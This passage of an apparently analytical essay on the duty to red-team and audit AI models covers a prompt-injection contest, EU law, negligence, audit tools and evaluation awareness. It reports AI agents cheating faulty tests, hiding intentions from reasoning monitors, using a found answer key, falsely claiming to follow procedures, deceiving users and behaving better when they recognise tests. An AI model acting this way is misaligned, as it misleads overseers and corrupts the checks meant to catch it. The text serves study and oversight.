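Gray Swan ran a more recent contest on indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes. In this kind of attack, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A loan applicant would be doing this if she hid instructions to the bank's model in her accounts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 different attempts against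 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced both models, so these rates are little evidence about current systems, but the contest is still useful evidence about the method. Prizes totalled $40,000, less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the organisers' costs and a great deal of unpaid effort.

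The reported success rate depends on whether the organisers count all attempts or only submissions. Participants could try an attack, see the response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Successes were 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. A bank couldn't infer from either percentage how often its own system would fail. The attackers could see the whole conversation before the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn and couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on this single-turn weakness and not as a forecast of real attacks.

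Two of their findings bear on how long a red team should search and how far a fault can spread. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off, though the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many successes may be small variations on the same fault. Some attack strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate how widely faults are shared, but a fault in one company's model is at least a reason for other companies to check theirs.

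### Bribing a nurse 10,000 times

A hospital may check its drug cupboard against its records, but it wouldn't test a nurse by sending 10,000 strangers to offer her money for morphine. The nearest human counterpart is far less intensive. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, lists "periodic personnel integrity testing" as a way to check a developer's protections against its own staff.

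People object to such tests partly because they resemble entrapment. In American law, a defendant can plead entrapment if officials induced him to commit a crime he wasn't already disposed to commit. It seems unfair to punish him for a weakness that ordinary life might never have exposed, and the officials have caused the kind of crime they are supposed to prevent.

Neither complaint carries over easily to a model. A red team stages the harm, so nobody has to be hurt, and it aims to repair the model rather than punish it. Bad results may hurt the developer, but nobody has tempted the developer into anything. The developer is more like a lock manufacturer whose locks a locksmith tries to pick before they go on sale.

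Still, it is somewhat odd to compare a machine's worst behaviour under provocation with a person's ordinary record. Suppose a nurse and a model each have a 0.1 per cent chance of giving in to any one improper request. If the nurse receives five such requests in her career, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that she will ever give in. If the model receives 1,000 a day, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it will give in on the first day. The model is more likely to give in at least once only because it receives far more requests.

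That is a good reason not to call the model less honest than the nurse, but it does little to justify letting the model handle the requests. The risk to patients depends on the total number of failures, which rises with the number of attempts. A weakness in one nurse is also limited to her, whereas every copy of the model has the same weakness, and anybody with an internet connection may be able to look for it. The case for judging a machine by the worst behaviour people can provoke from it therefore depends on how many people can provoke it and how much harm can follow.

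Hostile tests aren't a fair way to judge everything about the machine. If a skilled team needs a month to make the loan model reveal a customer's balance, the bank has learned that it should restrict the model's access to customer records, but almost nothing about whether the model treats older applicants fairly. Tests also have to use attacks that somebody might really attempt. A test that gives the attacker information no outsider could obtain may reveal a weakness, but the bank shouldn't treat that weakness as equal to one that a teenager could exploit from home.

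### When to stop searching

The bank can calculate that 520 pairs are enough to detect a three-point age gap, and stop when it has run them. A red team has no equivalent number, and if successes keep rising with attempts, as they did in Gray Swan's contest, a rule requiring it to continue until it finds nothing might never let it stop. Contests don't permanently end the search for failures either. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company reopened its arena in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents.

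An obligation to find every fault would be impossible to meet, so a reasonable duty has to specify an amount of effort. The resources of likely attackers are a sensible guide. If a successful fraud against a bank would bring in $50,000, a safeguard that costs $300 to defeat is far too weak. One that costs $60,000 to defeat would make the fraud unprofitable, unless the attacker could reuse the method or sell it. Someone who wants a weapon isn't trying to make a profit, so a developer has to consider what that person could afford to spend rather than what he would gain.

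Under Hand's formula, another week of searching is worthwhile in principle if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. In practice, the developer has to estimate the chance of finding something new from its logs. If testers with different backgrounds keep finding variations on one fault, the developer should repair that fault before paying for more attempts. If they keep finding unrelated faults, the developer has reason to delay the release.

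### The duty in European law

The European Union legally requires developers of the most advanced AI models to test them adversarially. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce those risks. *Recital 114* adds that evaluation is especially necessary before a model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent.

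Article 55 does not specify a number of attempts or a pass mark, though the code of practice supplies some of the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. A developer that relies on neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

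Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, the testers' ability to draw out what a model can do must at least match that of the people likely to misuse it. They must also test the model with the kind of tools it will have in use, and check whether its safeguards survive deliberate pressure. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. It normally requires independent outside testers as well, though a developer may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. (It also gives outside testers some protection from retaliation.)

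These rules define the duty by effort, which suits a search with no natural end. The required effort also grows as the field advances, because the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, which goes beyond best practice. But signatories choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must leave a safety margin in case tests missed something, but the code doesn't set its size. A developer could search thoroughly, find a serious weakness and still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

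The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its AI Office now enforces them, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) says the office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, so the office has a modest capacity to do its own testing and will probably have to rely heavily on developers' records of their tests.

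Article 55 wouldn't directly help the shop owner. It applies to developers, and the code concentrates on weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A bank that rents one of these models can't assume that the developer has tested it with the bank's documents and customer records. If the bank has a duty to run those tests itself, that duty must come from somewhere else, such as negligence law.

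### Whether skipping the search is negligent

A developer sued over an agent's conduct might say that nobody could have predicted it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the problem behind this defence, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine acts in ways its manufacturer can't foresee or control, it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Red-teaming weakens the defence because a developer can provoke the agent and see what it does, rather than having to predict its behaviour from its design. A reasonable search can still miss faults, and for serious public harm Krook would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

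Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that existing negligence law can supply much of the duty to test systems against hostile use. They propose that courts treat a system's safeguards as evidence of how careful its developer was. They say a failure to red-team the system for ways round its safeguards "would be strong evidence of a breach" of the developer's duty of care. They call red-teaming the industry standard, citing American government guidance and the public commitments that leading developers made in 2023. In January 2025 the government rescinded an executive order that had endorsed the practice, but they think the standard survived.

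This is Mukherjee and Chang's argument, not a court ruling, but it fits *The T.J. Hooper* well because leading developers already use red teams. They add that a developer that ignores warnings in its own system's logs is arguably in a worse position than the tug owner, who had failed to get the equipment needed to receive warnings.

They also say that easily defeated safeguards are an unreasonable design choice if stronger ones were feasible. Evidence like FAR.AI's comparison could prove that they were. If two models' safeguards withstand conditions under which two others' can be defeated for less than $300, the developers of the weaker models will find it hard to argue that stronger safeguards were not feasible. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard containing only defences that some developers already use.

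To win damages, the injured person must prove both carelessness and that it caused her loss, which means showing that a reasonable red team would probably have found the fault. The repeated-attempt formula can help estimate that probability. If a fault appears in one attempt in 1,000, a team that made 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly have seen it. If it appears in one in a million, the same team would have had about a 1 per cent chance. A skilled team might do much better than these figures because it doesn't choose its attempts at random, so a court would also need to hear from people who do this work.

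The same evidence can protect a developer that searched properly. Mukherjee and Chang think that documented compliance with the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, could strengthen the developer's defence. A developer would need more than a statement that the model "passed red-teaming" to show a court what it had looked for. It could do so with a log of 10,000 varied attempts that also recorded the testers' qualifications and the repairs that followed.

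## Auditing general conduct against a published standard

A red team can find out whether somebody could trick the bank's model into revealing a customer's balance. It learns much less about the model's ordinary conduct, such as whether it admits a mistake or follows its instructions when a deadline is close. An auditor needs a standard to judge this conduct. A loan officer's standard is spread across a contract, a staff handbook and the habits of the trade, and nobody tests her on most of it. Several AI developers now publish the standard for their models in a behaviour document.

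### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The company uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the document, and promises to be open, for example in system cards, about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. An employer could hardly promise the same about its staff, because it wouldn't know where their behaviour departed from what it intended.

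On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

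Microsoft's rule about failing a task is easy to test, because an auditor can set a task that nobody could finish within the rules and see what the model does. Testing for care is much harder, because sensible people may disagree about what a caring reply would be. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) made a related criticism of Anthropic's approach before the present constitution appeared, saying that Anthropic let the model decide how to balance competing principles and so had not specified what it should do when they conflicted. Anthropic's answer, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), is that models can't exercise good judgement in new situations if they "mechanically follow specific rules". If both are right, auditors will have most trouble scoring the cases that a document leaves to the model's judgement.

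One way to test a broad document is to look for the places where it requires something distinctive. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes 40 areas in which the constitution is specific enough to differ from what any well-behaved model would do. An investigating model builds scenarios that force a choice between the constitution's approach and the generic one, and each transcript gets a score from −3, a clear violation, to +3. If the scenarios didn't focus on these differences, a model could score well for generally good behaviour without having learned anything from the constitution.

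### From a clause to a score

An auditor could test the bank's loan agent on a clause like Microsoft's as follows.

1. Write down what would count as breaking the clause.
2. Invent situations in which keeping it costs something. The agent might have to finish 40 loan reviews by five o'clock, when one of them needs a credit report that it has no permission to open and a colleague has left her password in a shared note.
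3. Give each situation to an auditing model, which plays everyone and everything else: the manager asking about progress, the database refusing access, the note.
4. Let the exchange run for many turns, because the agent may resist the first request and give in to the fifth.
5. Have a separate judging model score the transcript and cite the passages that support its score.
6. Have people read a sample, including transcripts that the judge passed.

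*SpecEval* (2025) describes a simpler version, which turns every statement in a developer's specification into test prompts and has a judging model mark each response pass or fail.

The best-known tool for the longer version is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company transferred Petri's development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, when the third version came out. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made situations, each a short description from which the auditing model invents the user and writes the target's instructions. A conversation can last 30 turns, and the judge can score it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions. If the target resists, the auditing model can rewind the conversation and try another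 approach.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for an earlier version. Each model went through 181 situations with each of two auditing models, and three judges, each from a different developer, scored the 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or helping with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for repeatedly doing things nobody had asked for and misrepresenting them when questioned. Those models are now old, and the results depend on which situations the researchers chose, so Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores. The results can show that one model deceives users more than another in the same situations, but not how many of the bank's customers either would deceive.

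Bloom, a companion tool that now works with Petri, measures one behaviour at a time. The user describes the behaviour, and models work out what it involves, invent scenarios, play them through and score them. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) measured four behaviours in 16 models, including self-preservation and flattery of users' delusions. They ran three sets of 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all, and needed only a few days to design and generate the tests.

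A low score may mean that the model behaves well or that the auditor is weak. To tell which, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish them from unmodified models. It could for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model did just as much. The results also depended heavily on the auditing model. For one habit, growing steadily peppier, most auditors found a gap of about six points on the ten-point scale between the modified and unmodified models, while GPT-5 found a gap of one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since released 56 models with implanted behaviours that the models don't disclose when asked, so that auditors can test their tools on known faults.

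### When the judge is wrong

Judging models also make mistakes. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judging models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The next best reached 0.75. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores on different readings.

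An auditor can correct for such mistakes by having people check the transcripts that the judge flagged and some that it passed. Say the judge flags 100 of 5,000 transcripts of the password test. People read all 100 and confirm violations in 70. They also read 400 of the other 4,900, chosen at random, and find violations in two, or 0.5 per cent.

| | Transcripts | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 100 | 70 |
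| Passed by the judge | 4,900 | about 24.5 |
| Total | 5,000 | about 94.5 (1.9%) |

The corrected rate of 1.9 per cent is close to the judge's 2 per cent only because the violations the judge missed happen to offset most of its 30 false alarms. An auditor who checked only the flagged transcripts would have reported 1.4 per cent and missed about a quarter of the violations.

The estimate of 24.5 is also uncertain because it rests on two transcripts. Finding two violations in 400 passed transcripts is consistent with a miss rate from 0.06 to 1.8 per cent, so the true rate of violations could be between about 1.5 and 3.2 per cent. If people read 1,600 of the passed transcripts and found eight violations, the range would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. Reading more passed transcripts improves the estimate more than arguing over the flagged ones.

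Checking is especially important when the developer supplies the judge. *SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a model should consistently satisfy its developer's specification when judged by the developer's own model. A developer has little excuse if its model fails this test. But if the model and the judge misread a clause in the same way, the judge will miss the error, so a bank should also use a judge from another company.

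### One reply to everyone

Even an accurate judge can go wrong by treating each conversation as if only one person could have sent the message. Imagine that 1,000 people a month send the bank's assistant the same message: "My father has dementia. How do I take money out of his account?" Of these, 980 are caring for a parent and 20 want to steal from one. A clerk at the counter sees one of them, and can ask questions and watch how they answer. If the assistant receives only the message, it can't treat the carers differently from the thieves.

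| Reply | Carers | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to log in as the father | 980 get quick help | 20 get quick help |
| Refuse to discuss it | 980 get nothing | 20 get nothing |
| Explain how to register a power of attorney, and what the bank will check | 980 get slower help | 20 get little they can use |

The model's choice of reply is therefore a policy, and an auditor should judge it by its effect on everyone likely to send the message. A judge who read only one transcript might prefer the first reply if the sender was a tired, honest daughter and the second if a thief had sent the same words. Because a model's output is partly random, the policy can also be to give each reply some of the time. If the model gives the first reply in 10 per cent of runs, about 98 carers and two thieves receive it each month.

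The right policy depends on the size of the harm as well as the number of people who would cause it. It might be right to give everyone directions to the nearest bank branch even if twenty in a thousand of those asking are thieves, but to refuse everyone instructions for making a dangerous virus even if only one in a million would misuse them.

A carer can fairly complain that this treats her as a suspect, and a clerk who had known her family for years would be wrong to treat her that way. The bank can meet part of her complaint by giving the model some of what the clerk knows, for example that she already holds a power of attorney, so that it need not answer her as it would a stranger. Clerks have policies too, in that they tend to answer similar people in similar ways. But unless the bank gives them a script, nobody can find out what those policies are without sending in the same customer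 many times, which is impractical.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Auditing models one at a time can miss faults that appear only when several work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited code written to fool the test and required an agent that couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why. These instructions closely resemble Microsoft's rule about failing a task.

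Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put them in teams where they could see each other's earlier code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating could also start without a teammate's example, since telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 out of 68 cheat.

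Because the agents started each run afresh, Vaid could change one thing at a time.

- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated anyway.
- When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted.
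- In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Psychologists have long known that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But nobody could test this by putting the same 256 employees through the same week twice, with their memory of the first week erased and one word changed in a shared file.

Most of these runs used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them involved programming. Models differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always last, and none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid took care to limit judge error. Only 78 per cent of the cheats flagged by the first automatic detector were real, but a revision raised this to more than 99 per cent. In every experiment,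 other language models also read all the flagged code and a tenth of the rest.

If the bank runs its loan agents as a team, it can't rely on a developer's test result for one agent working alone. The bank decides what the agents can see of each other's work and what the label "accepted" means, so the duty to test the team falls mainly on the bank.

### Checking the log instead of the reply

What a model writes about its own work can also mislead an auditor. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models to check 50 files by opening them one at a time, though they also had a tool that could process all the files at once. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions, then used the batch tool every time. No model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions with the plainest wording.

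The result is less damning than it sounds. When the request added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied at least 90 per cent of the time, though GPT-4o never did. A single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions. The models are also old. In another of Shin's tests, however, the models had no shortcut, yet in 96 per cent of sessions they still skipped an instruction to mask personal details before analysing a file. They recorded reasons for their decisions, as instructed, 97 per cent of the time. Shin's explanation is that training rewards what a model writes, and written reasons look helpful while masking doesn't.

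Shin then asked nine people to judge from the replies alone whether a model had followed its instructions. The majority didn't correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which it had. Language models acting as judges got 40 to 53 per cent of the sessions right on average, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. A program that read the log of the model's actions was right at least 95 per cent of the time. Shin also offers a proof that no reader could recover the gap from text alone, but the proof covers only behaviour that leaves no trace in the text, and it can't establish how much behaviour does that.

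People also say they have followed procedures when they haven't. Shin cites audits of surgical checklists that found a gap of 96.5 percentage points between reported and actual compliance. A hospital has to put an observer in the operating theatre to discover this, whereas the bank only has to keep the log of what its agent did and give it to the judge along with the reply.

### Testing again after every update

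An audit result applies to one version of a model with particular settings. Developers often update a model without changing its name, and a bank may retrain one on its own files. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test for whether such a change has altered a model's general tendencies, for example whether it declines chances to gain more access than its task needs.

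He first tested the same version twice. Any difference had to be noise, and on the test of self-interest it was typically about three percentage points. He then worked out the smallest real change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about three points for a model that nearly always gave the right answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

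Kaplan next retrained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, one model seemed almost unaffected as long as it reasoned step by step before answering. Its rate of good answers was 1.2 points lower than that of the same model retrained on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Organisations often turn reasoning down or off to save money, and a bank that does so can't assume the developer's test results still apply.

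A comparison between versions also suffers less from judge error than a single measurement does. Let *s* be the share of real violations that the judge catches and *f* the share of innocent transcripts that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of violations is *r*, the judge flags a share of *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *r*. When the auditor subtracts the old version's result from the new one's, the first *f* disappears and the difference is

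(*s* − *f*) × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

In the password test, *s* is about 74 per cent and *f* about 0.6 per cent, so the flag rate changes by roughly 73 per cent of any real change in the violation rate. If violations doubled to 3.8 per cent, flags would rise from 100 to about 169. The flags would understate a real change but wouldn't show a false one, provided that the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. A new version that writes more persuasive excuses could break that condition.

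Detecting a doubling takes about 2,100 transcripts from each version, by the same formula as for the age test. At $2 a transcript, each comparison would cost the bank about $8,400. The bank should rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on stored results, because Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results could differ by up to three points between servers. It can do this only if somebody has kept the old version.

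Kaplan changed his models on purpose and did not test any developer's own updates. He cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same. The bank cannot anticipate such a change unless the developer announces it, so the duty to retest depends on a duty for developers to disclose changes. Until developers do so reliably, the bank can run a small fixed set of cases every week and investigate if the results change.

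Some professions also retest people. Airline pilots, for instance, return to the simulator at regular intervals, which works because their skills usually fade slowly. A model can change completely overnight, so it has to be retested whenever it changes.

### A release that OpenAI withheld

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

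The closest counterpart in a profession may be the character check that American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Examiners look at an applicant's record and ask people who know her. They can't watch her handle a client's money 5,000 times, so they mostly exclude applicants for past conduct. OpenAI, by contrast, could withhold its model because of how it behaved in tests, before the public had used it.

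Treating a person that way would be harsh, for the same reason as with the nurse and the staged bribes, and a law graduate would lose her career if she were excluded. Withholding a model requires less evidence, because it mainly harms the company and the customers who have to wait.

The other difference is that examiners of lawyers don't earn the applicant's fees, while OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and stood to lose money by acting on the results. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Another developer with the same results might have gone ahead, but OpenAI's decision makes that harder to defend, just as the radios on other tugs weakened the owner's defence in *The T.J. Hooper*.

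### What a score leaves out

Good conduct requires more than passing the tests that somebody thought to write. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* distinguishes compliance with rules from integrity, and argues that AI systems will meet situations that no rulebook anticipated. A developer that trains its models to score well on tests may get compliance but neglect integrity.

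Audits have already produced misleading improvements. When Anthropic made Petri's situations more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had requested. From the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably missed the temptation, which now came later and among duller material. Training on a score can do more damage. Vaid describes earlier work in which developers rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

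These are good reasons not to train a model on the same tests that will judge it, and not to treat a high score as proof of good character, but they are weaker reasons against auditing. A judge can look for good conduct as well as prohibited conduct. One of Petri's dimensions covers whether the model did anything admirable, and the judge must cite the messages that support its answer. Auditors can also invent situations that the behaviour document doesn't cover, use each one only once, and ask people what a decent employee would have done. Without such tests, a customer who wanted to know whether a model had integrity would have to rely on the developer's assurance.

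The audit will still miss some conduct. A transcript of 30 turns can't show whether a customer felt humiliated a week later, and people who agree that a reply broke no rule may disagree about whether it was kind. The bank could ask a few experienced loan officers to read 50 ordinary conversations a month, without a score sheet, and mark anything that bothers them. If several of them mark the same thing, the auditor can write a test for it.

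## Checking that conduct under test matches conduct in use

When Kline and colleagues sent invented applications to large American employers, they spaced them out so that nobody would suspect an experiment. A bank testing its loan model has to disguise its tests too. Invented applicants tend to have tidy accounts and few irrelevant details, and a model that recognised them might treat them more fairly than real customers. The bank could then find no age gap in 520 pairs of test files while the model continued to discriminate against older applicants in real decisions.

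Pairing the files gives the bank some protection. If the model only approves more readily when it recognises a test, it approves more files at both ages, and much of the gap in approvals remains. But if it handles age more carefully during a test, the gap shrinks there but not in use. A red team or an automated audit usually has no such comparison.

### How often models recognise a test

To find out whether models can tell tests from real use, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (September 2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The top scorer, Claude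 Opus 4.6, is no longer current, so today's models may do better.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat scores from asking as an upper limit on awareness. Counting the model's unprompted mentions of a test gives a poor lower limit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5 per cent of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted 11.0 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3 per cent. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

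Developers can also look inside the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a model. The second learns to describe the first's internal numbers in words, and the third tries to rebuild those numbers from the description. Anthropic counts a description as good if the rebuilt numbers match the originals. Using this method, Anthropic found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It found such signs 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive actions, such as deleting important files, although Claude never said there that it recognised a test. They appeared in less than 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

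The descriptions can be wrong. In Anthropic's example, one mentions a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. But if the suspicions were random errors, they would probably have appeared in the real conversations too, so the contrast is some evidence that the model recognised the tests. The contrast may also partly reflect the kind of work, since both tests consisted of coding tasks and the conversations came from a general chat service.

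Other internal detectors have done poorly. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep its suspicions out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal state using three families of detector, which did not include Anthropic's method. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the best detector in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. On one of the four sets, none of them was distinguishable from chance. An auditor can't yet rely on such a detector to determine whether a model recognised a particular test.

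### Whether recognition changes what a model does

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Even if a model recognises every test, this does not distort the results as long as the model behaves as it otherwise would.

Some models have clearly acted on a suspicion that they were being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult web-research questions, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. The paper also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on training models not to scheme, or covertly pursue their own aims. The training reduced covert behaviour but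 also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic weakened some of the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

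Other research points the other way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff of reasoning models that anyone can download. The models behaved much the same on benchmarks whether or not their answers followed a statement such as "this is a test", and inserting such statements into their reasoning also made little difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. In Kaplan's drift tests, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the rest.

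These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model's statements are a poor guide to what it has recognised. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Across prompts, the signal's correlation with whether the model mentioned a test stayed below 0.19. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to show a harmless coding habit more often in test-like settings. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, and the difference in behaviour was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. So Knecht and colleagues could be right that mentioning a test has little effect on behaviour, even in a model whose behaviour depends heavily on recognising tests. In an independent experiment with 32,000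 runs, *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than anything the models wrote about being tested, which fits this explanation.

That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Apollo changed models' behaviour by changing what the models wrote in their reasoning. However, they used different models and studied covert actions, and a model under observation has more reason to avoid covert actions than to avoid wrong answers on a benchmark. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models. They found that a model's ability to detect a test, the change in its behaviour, and how easily either could be altered by intervening on the model's internals were mostly unrelated. Only one of 15 correlations between their measures was statistically significant.

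Models also don't always behave better when they think somebody is grading them. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with harmful requests in an average of 18.0 per cent of replies. Telling the models that a grader would assess the reply lowered this to 13.2 per cent, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2 per cent. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. A bank therefore has to measure how much tests overstate its own model's good behaviour, for each kind of conduct it cares about, rather than rely on a published figure.

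### Measuring the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the quantity to measure the *Evaluation Differential*, or ED. It is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts, *P*ₜ, minus its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use, *P*ᵤ:

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

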